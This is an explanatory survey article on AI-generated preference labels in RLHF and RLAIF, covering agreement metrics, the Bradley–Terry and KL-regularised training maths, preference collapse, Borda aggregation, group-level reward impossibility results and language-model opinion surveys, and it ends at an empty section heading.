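# Where AI preference labels diverge from human judgments on pluralistic, expert and cultural questions

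## AI preference labels and what counts as a divergence from people

An AI preference label is a language model's verdict that one response is better than another, used where a developer could have used a human verdict. Language models are the systems that produce text in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them partly on comparisons, in which a judge reads two possible answers to the same request and picks the better one. Paid workers originally did the judging, but since 2022 developers have given much of that work to other language models, which researchers call AI judges or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

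AI judges often agree with people and cost a small fraction as much. When they disagree with people, the cause is often more than random error. Their labels can match the views of some groups more closely than those of others, fail to reflect what a specialist or a local resident knows, or give one confident answer to a question that divides people. Developers use AI judges to rank finished models as well as to train them, so these disagreements affect both what a model learns and how its developers measure the result.

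### From two responses to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that such a model tends to reproduce the patterns of that text, including harmful and biased ones. The dominant remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its simplest form has four steps. First, people called annotators rank two or more of the model's responses. Second, if several annotators judged the same responses, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

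Suppose a prompt asks how to decline a friend's wedding invitation. The model writes two responses, one short and direct, the other long and apologetic. The annotator picks the apologetic one, and that choice is a single preference label. A reward model learns from many thousands of these labels to score the chosen response above the rejected one, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. It can then score responses that no annotator has read. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers also use reward scores to select training data and to rank several drafts before a user sees one. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, depends just as much on the labels, because it trains the language model on the labelled pairs themselves, without a separate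 reward model.

### Where an AI judge takes the annotator's place

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) takes preference labels from an AI instead of people and leaves the later steps unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing the human probability of preferring response y₁ to y₂ for a prompt x with an AI proxy for the same quantity. How well the proxy matches human preferences is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which people it is compared with.

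Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They wanted an assistant that would engage with harmful requests by explaining its objections, without collecting any human labels for harm. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained a model on the rewritten versions. For the preference stage, this model produced two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, most of them machine-written, that aimed to provoke harmful answers. A separate feedback model received the conversation, a written principle and the two responses as options (A) and (B), and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They drew the principle for each comparison at random from 16 they had written. One asked for what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", so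 the feedback model had to rely on an idea of politeness learned from its training text. The team combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning against it.

The researchers kept the probabilities as "soft" labels, so that a 60–40 judgment influenced the reward model less than a 99–1 judgment, and found that this worked much better than rounding to 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities tended toward 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped them to between 40 and 60 percent. A soft label therefore reflects the feedback model's own uncertainty, sometimes after adjustment. The procedure does not tie a label of 60 percent to the share of people who would choose that response.

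*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) tested whether AI labels train a model as well as human labels do. The researchers trained models on labels from each source and asked human raters to compare the results with a baseline that had no preference training. For summaries, raters preferred the AI-label model to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-label model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When compared directly, the two models tied. In a separate test, raters judged 88% of the AI-label model's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-label model. This is good evidence that AI labels can match human labels on average. But win rates pool all the raters, so two models could tie even if different groups of raters preferred different models.

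Public datasets of AI labels spread the practice beyond large companies. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yield 340,025 comparison pairs. A reward model trained only on these scores picked the human-preferred response 66.8% of the time, on average, across four datasets of human choices. Adding human data to the training raised that to 71.0%. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model, reworked the UltraFeedback recipe with a newer GPT judge and used the worst response in each set as the rejected one.

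### Cost and prevalence

AI preference labels have spread largely because they cost less than human ones. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate about $1.30 for a human comparison and one to two cents for a synthetic one, including the cost of writing the responses. In their experiments, synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every matched budget, up to $1,000. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of three models, but on summaries for none. An AI judge scored the results, so the comparison itself depends on AI labels.

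Lambert calls RLAIF "a default method" in the published literature, but says companies still treat human data as a major technical advantage. Outsiders can count published evaluations more easily than commercial training runs. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract methods from 14,171 conference papers and checked samples by hand. Among the 3,334 papers on text generation, the share using an AI judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an AI judge against human evaluation.

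*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of papers on long-form text using human evaluation at ACL, the main natural language processing conference, fell from 66% (192 of 289) in 2023 to 44% (351 of 806) in 2025. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) covers 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, of which 26 used an AI judge and six used human labels. Of the 61 papers that used some kind of automated judge, 14 validated it against human judgments.

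### Three ways to differ from people

Comparing an AI label with human judgment requires a reference group, the particular people whose judgments serve as the standard. The choice of group can determine whether the label counts as a divergence. For example, a user asks whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, and one response stresses the user's independence while the other stresses duty to the parent. If most younger readers choose independence and most older readers choose duty, an AI judge that picks independence agrees with most younger readers but not with most older ones. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) treats alignment as a quantity that "depends on who it is measured against".

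AI preference labels can also be wrong because the AI judge misses a relevant fact. Suppose two responses suggest a diet for a patient with kidney failure, and the better-written one includes several foods high in potassium. A dietitian would reject that response, but an AI judge that overlooks the potassium problem could choose it for its clear prose. Polling more laypeople would not correct the label. The same failure can occur when a question requires local knowledge, such as what to bring to a funeral in a particular region.

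Flattening replaces a real spread of judgments with one confident label. If 55 of 100 people prefer a blunt reply and 45 prefer a gentle one, a judge that always returns "blunt" matches the majority but omits the preference of the other 45. This loss is visible only when the judge's label is compared with the label distribution, the share of people who give each answer. Researchers use the term "diverging preferences" for comparisons where people prefer opposite responses.

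How much flattening matters depends on why annotators disagree. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, describe how researchers' view of this disagreement has changed. For decades researchers treated it as noise and removed it, usually by majority vote. Some then began to use it as a signal to improve models. Xu and colleagues argue for preserving it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They distinguish annotation error, such as a misread instruction or a misplaced click, from human label variation, which comes from ambiguous tasks and differing values. Citing an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, they report that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. On these figures, more than a fifth of all the comparisons involve disagreement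 that is not purely error.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias", while AI data are low-noise and high-bias. If Xu and colleagues are right, some of the noise in human data reflects what people think, so an AI judge that removes it discards real views along with mistakes. They concede that the two are still hard to tell apart in practice.

Mechanical faults are a separate problem. Many AI judges favour whichever response comes first, or the longer one, or one that the same model wrote. No group of people thinks a response is better because it comes first, and a researcher can detect this fault without asking anyone, by swapping the order and checking whether the verdict changes. Lee and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Banerjee and colleagues took 32 judgments per pair in random order and used the majority. Length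 is less clear-cut. *Olmo 3* controls for its GPT judge's tendency to prefer longer responses, but people sometimes prefer longer answers too, and for good reasons.

Fixing these faults does not reduce the larger divergences, because a perfectly consistent judge can still consistently favor one group. The judge in the Banerjee experiment gave the same verdict in about 92% of its votes on helpfulness and 88% on summaries, but the researchers caution that such consistency does not show that a judge reflects human preferences.

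### How researchers measure the gap

Percentage agreement is the share of comparisons in which the AI and human labels mark the same response as preferred. Lee and colleagues round the AI's judgment before comparing, so a 60–40 preference counts as a full vote. For summaries, they also kept only the comparisons where the human annotator had reported high confidence, which excluded close calls.

Two judges who toss coins agree half the time, and two who nearly always choose the same side agree more often still. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

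κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge picks each side. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. Raw agreement and kappa can rank pairs of judges in opposite orders. In the data of Banerjee and colleagues, two people agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons, with a kappa of 0.58, while two AI judges agreed on 84% of a larger set, with a kappa of only 0.44. The formula implies chance agreement of roughly 52% for the people and 71% for the AI judges, which mostly picked the same side. The number of answer options also affects kappa. When Mei and colleagues checked their own annotators, 81% agreement on yes-or-no questions and 69% on multiple-choice questions gave almost the same kappa, 0.51 and 0.52.

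AI labels should be judged against how often people agree with each other, because no single label can match everyone when people disagree. The main AI judge in the Banerjee study agreed with each of the two people between 66% and 78% of the time. The people agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries, so by this standard the judge did about as well as a person. However, this reference group is very small, since both people co-wrote the paper and they labelled only 50 comparisons per task.

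When judges give scores instead of choosing between responses, researchers report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares their rank orders. A judge that scores every response exactly one point higher than people do still has a correlation of 1. Overall scores can also hide disagreement on specific criteria. Yang and colleagues found that AI judges' ratings track human ratings of overall quality, but agreement drops sharply on criteria such as fluency.

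On ordered scales, a prediction close to the true answer deserves partial credit. A measure in *Mind the Gaps* (2026) divides the average error by the scale's range and subtracts the result from 1. On a seven-point scale, predicting 6 when the true answer is 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. This score can be high even when the predictions don't reproduce the spread of people's answers. If half of a group answers 3 and half answers 5, a model that predicts 4 for everyone also scores 0.833, though nobody chose 4.

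To compare whole label distributions, researchers use the earth mover's distance (EMD), also called the Wasserstein distance. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) defines it as the minimum work that turns one distribution into the other. On an ordered scale, work is the share of answers to be moved times the number of steps each has to travel. Santurkar and colleagues convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

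similarity = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

K is the number of possible answers, and K − 1 is the largest possible distance. Suppose every person answers 2 on a five-point scale and every AI label is 4. Each answer is two steps from the AI label, so the similarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, although no AI label matches any person's answer. If half the people answer 1, the other half answer 5, and every AI label is 3, the distance is again two steps and the similarity is still 0.5. The score is therefore the same whether the AI labels misplace a consensus or miss a split, and distinguishing the two requires looking at the distributions. Middling scores need similar care, since the similarity is 0.7 when people are spread evenly over all five answers and every AI label is 3. With two candidate responses, K is 2, and the 55–45 split over the blunt reply gives a similarity of 0.55 with a unanimous AI label.

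### What an annotator is for

A measured gap between AI and human labels counts as an error only if the human label was the right target. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of why annotators' judgments should guide a model. On the extension account, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to settle. On the evidence account, they provide information about something independent of the designers, either a fact or a community's standards. On the authority account, annotators are entitled to decide because they are a representative group, much like a small legislature. Each account suits different tasks and ways of checking a label.

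| Account | Coyne's example | Who should judge | Agreement among annotators as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model's tone be excited or neutral? | People who reproduce the designers' judgment | Suitable |
| Evidence about facts | Is the medication dosage correct? | People with expertise | Suitable |
| Evidence about community standards | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | A representative group, or good detectors of its views | Out of place |
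| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a contested election? | A random, representative group | Out of place |

In the song lyrics example, suppose 60 of 100 randomly chosen adults prefer the response that quotes the lyrics in full, while an AI judge always picks the censored version. If the annotators' job is to extend a company policy of censoring lyrics, the AI label is correct and the adults' preferences are irrelevant. If the label is evidence of community standards, any single answer is wrong, including the AI judge's, because the fact in question is the 60–40 split. On the authority account, the adults' choice settles the matter, and the AI judge has no such authority even when it agrees with the majority. Kappa suits the extension and factual cases, where annotators should agree. A distance between distributions is a better measure for community standards, because the label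 should also record disagreement.

Real projects mix the accounts. In Constitutional AI, on Coyne's reading, the designers extend their own judgment when they write the principles (in some versions members of the public write them). The model then applies the principles using meanings of words like "harmful" that it learned from its training text, which is closer to evidence about how people use those words. Instructions to human annotators are often just as mixed. Coyne notes that annotators asked to check whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" are left unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their personal views.

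The datasets used as the human standard have the same ambiguity. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, who collected human comparisons of summaries, defined a good summary "according to our judgments", which is why Coyne classifies their work as extension. Lee and colleagues later used those comparisons as the human preferences that AI labels should match. A high match rate therefore partly measures agreement with what the OpenAI researchers wanted from a summary.

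## What one label per comparison can and cannot represent

An AI judge can also reach a high match rate with human labels just by always giving the majority's answer. On a question that divides people, such a judge agrees with a randomly chosen person more often than another person would. Its labels are then used to train a reward model, which is used to train another model, and each step can remove more of the original disagreement.

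### Why erasing disagreement raises agreement

Suppose a share p of people prefer response A and the rest prefer response B. A judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person at rate max(p, 1 − p). Two random people agree if both prefer A, which has probability p², or both prefer B, which has probability (1 − p)². When 60% of people prefer A, the judge agrees with a random person 60% of the time, while two random people agree only 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time.

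For any majority share p, the judge's lead is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

A judge that always picks the majority answer agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, except when they split evenly or agree completely. The gap is largest when 75% of people prefer the same answer; the judge then scores 75% and people score 62.5%. If 60% of people prefer A, a judge that always picks A scores 60%, while one that picks A at random 60% of the time scores only 52%. A judge that ignores disagreement therefore scores higher on percentage agreement than one that reproduces it.

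*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in ratings of software work. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also handles ordered scales. In one task, six human raters and GPT-4 scored how well commit messages, the short notes that accompany code changes, gave the reason for a change. On messages where the human scores differed by two points or more, GPT-4's agreement with the median human score was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40. That comparison favors GPT-4, because a median smooths out individual quirks. When the researchers compared each rater with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

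On contested code summaries, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place, and the human's lead was similar in size to the judge's. *Beyond correlation* (2024) gives a more extreme case, where even random labels can appear to do better when more items are contested. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any third label must match one of them.

### From a split in opinion to a reward gap

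The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a reward r and predicts the share of people who prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Solving for it gives

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 60–40 split implies a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If an AI judge picks A 95% of the time, the gap is ln 19, or about 2.94.

Training finds this gap by minimising a loss. If a share p of labels favour A and the reward model predicts a share s, its average loss on the pair is −p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is lowest when s = p. One label per comparison can therefore preserve a split in opinion, provided the labels come from different people. If 1,000 people each judge one of 1,000 similar pairs, and 600 choose the blunt reply while 400 choose the gentle one, the reward model still learns a gap of 0.41.

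The split disappears when a single source gives the same answer every time. If an AI judge picks the blunt reply in all 1,000 pairs, a larger score gap always lowers the loss, so the gap grows until training ends or a penalty holds the scores down. Taking a majority vote among several annotators also removes the split from human data.

Soft labels avoid this problem only if they match the share of people who prefer each response. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of an AI judge's ratings with the spread of human ratings on 1,000 examples. The correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity.

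### How training amplifies the gap

KL-regularised training pushes a language model toward high-scoring responses but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. It maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. For two responses, let q₀ be the starting probability of A and q its probability after training. The quantity to maximise is

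q r_A + (1 − q) r_B − β [q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

r_A − r_B = β [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(q₀/(1 − q₀))]

and rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

The final odds of A are the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). For a model that starts out giving A and B equally often, this produces A at the following rates:

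| β | Labels match people (60% A) | AI judge's labels (95% A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, training reproduces the labels' split, so the 35-point difference between the columns comes entirely from the AI judge. At β = 0.1, training raises the odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, so even a model trained on accurate labels produces A 98% of the time. In that case, optimisation causes nearly all of the loss, and replacing the AI judge with a perfectly representative panel would change the result by less than two points.

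Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the model virtually ignores minority preferences. They show that this can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With no KL penalty, a 51–49 split is enough to make the language model give only the majority's response. With the penalty, the model reproduces the split exactly only if the penalty's weight, β, is 1 and the model was equally likely to give either response before training.

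Real models rarely start by giving two responses equal probability. If a model initially gives A 10% of the time, training with accurate labels and β = 1 raises that to only 14%, although 60% of people prefer A. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting probabilities tended to be close to 0 or 1. Their method replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes each response's probability proportional to e^r. A reward gap of 0.41 then yields a 60–40 split whatever the starting probabilities. A practical version brought the two models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences, on the researchers' own measure. The method still aims to match the reward model, so if the labels favoured A 95% of the time, the trained model would produce A that often, even if only 60% of people preferred it.

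Whether collapse to the majority's response is a fault depends on the aim. If each user gets one reply, a model that always gives A suits 60% of users, while one that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time suits only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But if the model always gives A, the same 40% of users lose out every time, and users cannot tell from the replies that opinion is divided.

### Strength of preference

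A label records which response a person prefers but not by how much. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Their labels train the chatbot to leave out information that low-income students badly need.

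Suppose response A leaves out the grants and response B includes them. The 55% of users with high incomes value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 45% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average values are

A: 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.33

B: 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.725

A wins the vote, but B is worth more than twice as much on average. The labels cannot reveal this. If the 55% valued A at 1 and B at 0, and the 45% valued A at 0.5 and B at 0.6, the vote would be the same, but A would average 0.775 and B only 0.27. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. (The averages assume that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's, which is itself contestable.)

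Inconsistent answers can restore some of the lost information, because people who barely care may pick either response. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each person their own Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A:

1 / (1 + e^−k(value of A − value of B))

k measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. At k = 5, the high-income users pick A only 62% of the time, while the low-income users pick B over 99% of the time, so B wins with 65% of the labels. At k = 50, people choose almost without error and A wins again. Labels from an AI judge that gives the same verdict every time don't show how strong a preference is.

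Gölz and colleagues measure the damage as distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method delivers, in the worst case. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is about 2.5 at k = 5. To prove this, they construct a population where a small minority values one response at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else slightly prefers the rest. They balance the groups so that every pair splits 50–50, which leaves no way to find the response that the minority values so highly.

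Without a KL penalty, RLHF's worst-case distortion is above this floor but no higher than the floor's square, about 6.4 at k = 5. When the model must also stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. That result requires the compared responses to differ greatly from what the starting model usually produces. The researchers leave open what happens when the responses are typical of the starting model, which is closer to Constitutional AI, where the model itself wrote both responses. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the floor in every case they study. The goal of this method is a model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against any permitted alternative.

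Others are more optimistic about RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 reply by Oko and colleagues subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". It also reviews evidence that developers could ask each person for two comparisons, which under certain assumptions is enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

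### Three or more responses and the Borda count

With more than two responses, a reward model has to combine several pairwise splits into one ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, it ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative.

Suppose 60% of people rank a blunt reply first, a gentle one second and an evasive one last. The other 40% rank them gentle, evasive, blunt.

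| Reply | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to gentle | Preferred to evasive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Evasive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The blunt reply wins a majority against each alternative, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives the gentle reply the highest reward because everyone prefers it to the evasive one. The model predicts that 42% of people prefer the blunt reply to the gentle one, but 60% do.

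An AI judge that always sided with the majority would put the blunt reply first. Halpern and colleagues explain that majority-vote labels replace the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. Reducing each comparison to its majority label can therefore change which response wins, as well as the size of its lead.

The proof of the Borda result is short. At the lowest point of the loss, a small change to the reward of any response y has no effect, and this requires

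average over responses z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) = Borda count of y

The left side is the model's predicted win rate for y, and it rises with r(y). A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a separate, unrestricted score for every response. Real reward models compute all their scores with shared parameters, which can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward based on a weighted sum of fixed features can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A. The result also depends on which candidate responses are compared. If the developer drops the evasive reply, the blunt one wins 60–40. Adding near-copies of a response, which language models often produce, can also change the rewards.

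Borda favours compromise responses that no group strongly opposes, though this can reward blandness. It gives extreme values less weight than an average would. This disadvantages the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the reward ranking matches average value when differences between people are random and follow the same pattern for every response. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), however, predicts that Borda-like training will dilute what large groups want, lose rare but important preferences, and let annotators gain influence by labelling strategically.

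Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when one reward model is trained on labels that follow different standards. In the human dataset they used, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of these prompts, compared with 25% for a model trained on both sets of labels. The reward model in Constitutional AI is trained on a similar mixture.

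### Why one reward cannot fit every group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) proves that a single reward must misrepresent groups whose preferences differ from the rest. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to a group that prefers A with probability 0.9, and the other 20% to a group that prefers A with probability 0.1. The pooled share preferring A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which is 0.16 from the majority's figure but 0.64 from the minority's. With two groups, the pooled share's distance from each group's figure is the gap between the two groups multiplied by the other group's share of the labels.

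Their impossibility result carries this over to the reward model's parameters. For a group that supplies a share η of the labels, the parameters of the single reward differ from those of the group's own reward by at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

D is an upper limit on the size of the reward model's features. ε is how much further this group's preferences are from those of a comparison group the researchers choose than the next most distant group's are. They show that a model trained on the single reward falls short of the group's ideal model, and that the gap is larger when the group is small or unusual and when β is low.

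The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, and one group that stands out as the most distant. "Impossibility" means that one reward cannot match every group exactly, though a compromise could still be acceptable to all of them. When an AI judge supplies the labels, the groups no longer contribute any, so the labels are not even a compromise between them. If the judge picks A 95% of the time, the minority's distance from the labels grows from 0.64 to 0.85.

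Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea by using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with opposing tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted the choices of the group that would later be the minority 70% of the time. Its accuracy for that group fell to 49% when the majority was twice as large and to 42% when it was ten times as large, while accuracy for the majority stayed above 70%. The drop supports the theory, but it is not evidence about real populations because the researchers designed the groups to disagree.

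One proposed solution is to learn a separate reward for each group and train the language model to serve whichever group is currently worst off. In one test, with GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model beat the original model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained on a single reward, learned from a ten-to-one mix of the two groups' preferences, won 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The method protects a tiny group as much as a large one, which is an advantage or a drawback depending on what the group wants.

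Later proposals drop the single reward in other ways. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe training a set of reward functions that split in the same proportions as the annotators. If annotators favor A by 60–40, three out of five reward functions might prefer A. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward from a few of their choices. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes influence in proportion to population. It also describes cases where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no single winner can represent the lack of consensus. All three proposals need data on how people differ, and one verdict from one AI judge does not provide it.

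### How often real labels are in this position

These proofs show what can happen, and several rely on populations built to produce the worst case. Only data can show how often real labels come close to it. Collecting several people's judgments of the same pair shows how often opinion splits, and a developer can check β and the model's starting probabilities directly. Strength of preference is harder to measure. Even a complete record of every user's choices would not show how often a 55–45 vote for A occurs when the average values are 0.33 and 0.725.

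## Opinion surveys answered by language models and reward models

In public-opinion surveys, thousands of people answer the same questions and report their age, income, politics and other traits. Since 2023, researchers have also asked language models these questions and compared the models' answers with each group's. The comparison shows which groups a model's answers resemble, and whether the answers reproduce the spread of opinion within a group. It is only indirect evidence about AI preference labels, because a model answering a survey gives an opinion instead of choosing between two responses, as an AI judge does.

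### From a survey question to a distribution

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced the method that later studies followed. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the US-based Pew Research Center, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The researchers showed a model each question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next piece of text. They dropped any "refused" option and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

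Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%, and the remaining 50% goes to other text. Rescaling the three probabilities to sum to 100% gives an answer of 60–30–10. The model's similarity to a group that answered 50–30–20 is then 0.9, as measured by earth mover's distance. Averaging over all the questions gives the model one score for each group.

### What the first surveys found

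Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. None matched the US public as well as even the least typical of the 60 groups did. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, came closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's tuned models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences, came closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The scores for two OpenAI models show what "closest" means here:

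| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model's answers are further than the base model's from those of every group in the table, and liberals are among the groups it moved away from least. Its gaps between groups are also modest. On a five-point question, the 0.060 gap between liberals and very conservative people is about a quarter of a step, and the 0.016 gap between rich and poor is less than a tenth of a step.

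Part of the reason for the lower scores is that the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, including approval of Joe Biden. When the researchers sharpened each group's answers toward its most common one, the model's answers resembled those of liberals and moderates. The model reproduced the majority view in these groups but not the views of people who disagreed. Its political lean also varied by topic, and even this model's answers on religion aligned with those of conservatives.

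In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with human feedback and Constitutional AI, and measured the similarity between its answers and each country's as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance compares each distribution with the average of the two and ignores the order of the options, so "agree" is as far from "strongly agree" as from "strongly disagree".

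The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Flattening appeared again when the model was asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. It gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. When the questions were translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers still were not closest to those of people who speak these languages.

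Asking the model how someone from a particular country would answer moved its responses toward that country's, but sometimes too far, producing a stereotype. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt asked how a Russian would answer.

### Newer language models

Later models still show the regional lean. In *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 Chinese and Western models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek. They report persistent US-centred bias in the Western models and unstable values in models from both regions. They also found that younger people were poorly represented, whereas in OpinionQA the poorly represented group was people over 65. This suggests that the worst-represented group can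 change with the model and the survey.

Current models are good at estimating how groups differ when prompted to. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between a group's answers and the national figure. When the models' estimates differed from the national figure, they were in the right direction 87–88% of the time. The models gave exactly the national figure in 14–20% of cases, and counting these as half right, their accuracy was 79–83%.

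Simulating individual people works less well. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used persona prompting, telling GPT-6 Sol to answer as each of 640 personas with a given age, sex, education and region. The answers did not match the real population's, and the mismatch recurred with other models and response formats. Neither test measures what a model prefers when no prompt mentions a group, which is how AI judges usually work.

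### Reward models and the softmax step

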